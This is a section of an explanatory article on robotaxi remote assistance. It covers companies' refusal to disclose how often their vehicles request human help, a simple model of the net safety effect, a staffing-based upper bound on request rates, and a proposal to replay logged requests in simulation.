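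### Why the net effect on safety is unknown

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo and Tesla said the figures would reveal trade secrets. Waymo also argued that the raw number isn't important, because its cars resolve most requests by themselves, and said requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility said companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Cummings suspects that the companies refused because the figures would make it clear "how not-capable these systems really are" (quoted in Futurism).

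Waymo and May Mobility have a point if the aim is to rank the companies' software. A cautious car that asks before every odd junction may be safer than one that rarely asks. But nobody can estimate how remote assistance affects safety without knowing how often cars use it. Let *r* be the number of requests per million miles, *b* the share of requests in which help prevents an injury, and *m* the number of injuries per million miles that wrong answers and waiting cause. The net number of injuries prevented is

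*r* × *b* − *m*.

Suppose that help prevents an injury in one request out of 1,000, and that wrong answers and waiting cause two injuries per million miles. Assistance would then prevent one injury and cause two if cars made 1,000 requests per million miles, but it would prevent 100 and cause two if they made 100,000. In practice *b*, the share of requests in which help prevents an injury, would probably fall as cars asked more often, because more requests would be needless. An analyst would therefore need to know both *b* and the request rate.

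Staffing gives only a loose upper limit on *r*. If Waymo's 70 assistants took 30 seconds per request and never rested, they could answer 8,400 requests per hour. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles per week, or about 24,000 miles per hour, so assistants could answer at most about one request every 3 miles. A fleet that needed help once every 3,000 miles would also be within that limit.

Waymo's crash record doesn't show whether the assistants made the cars safer. The company reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles, but that figure covers the cars and assistants together. It also leaves out the delayed ambulance and the passed school bus, because neither involved a crash.

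Public evidence about individual requests is incomplete. If an assistant stops a car from driving into a flooded street, nothing happens, so nobody outside the company hears about it. Wrong answers can also go unnoticed. Koopman explains that most of the school-bus reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing a robotaxi pass a bus.

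The companies could fill much of this gap with data they already have. Waymo logs every exchange between an assistant and a car. It could replay a sample of requests in simulation with and without the assistant's answer, as Jiang and colleagues did for their exploring robot, and count how often the answer prevented or caused a collision. The estimate would also have to include waiting times during the busiest hours, since an average of a few seconds can obscure long waits like those that afternoon in San Francisco. According to School Bus Fleet, Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate further and is working on legislation to regulate remote operators.
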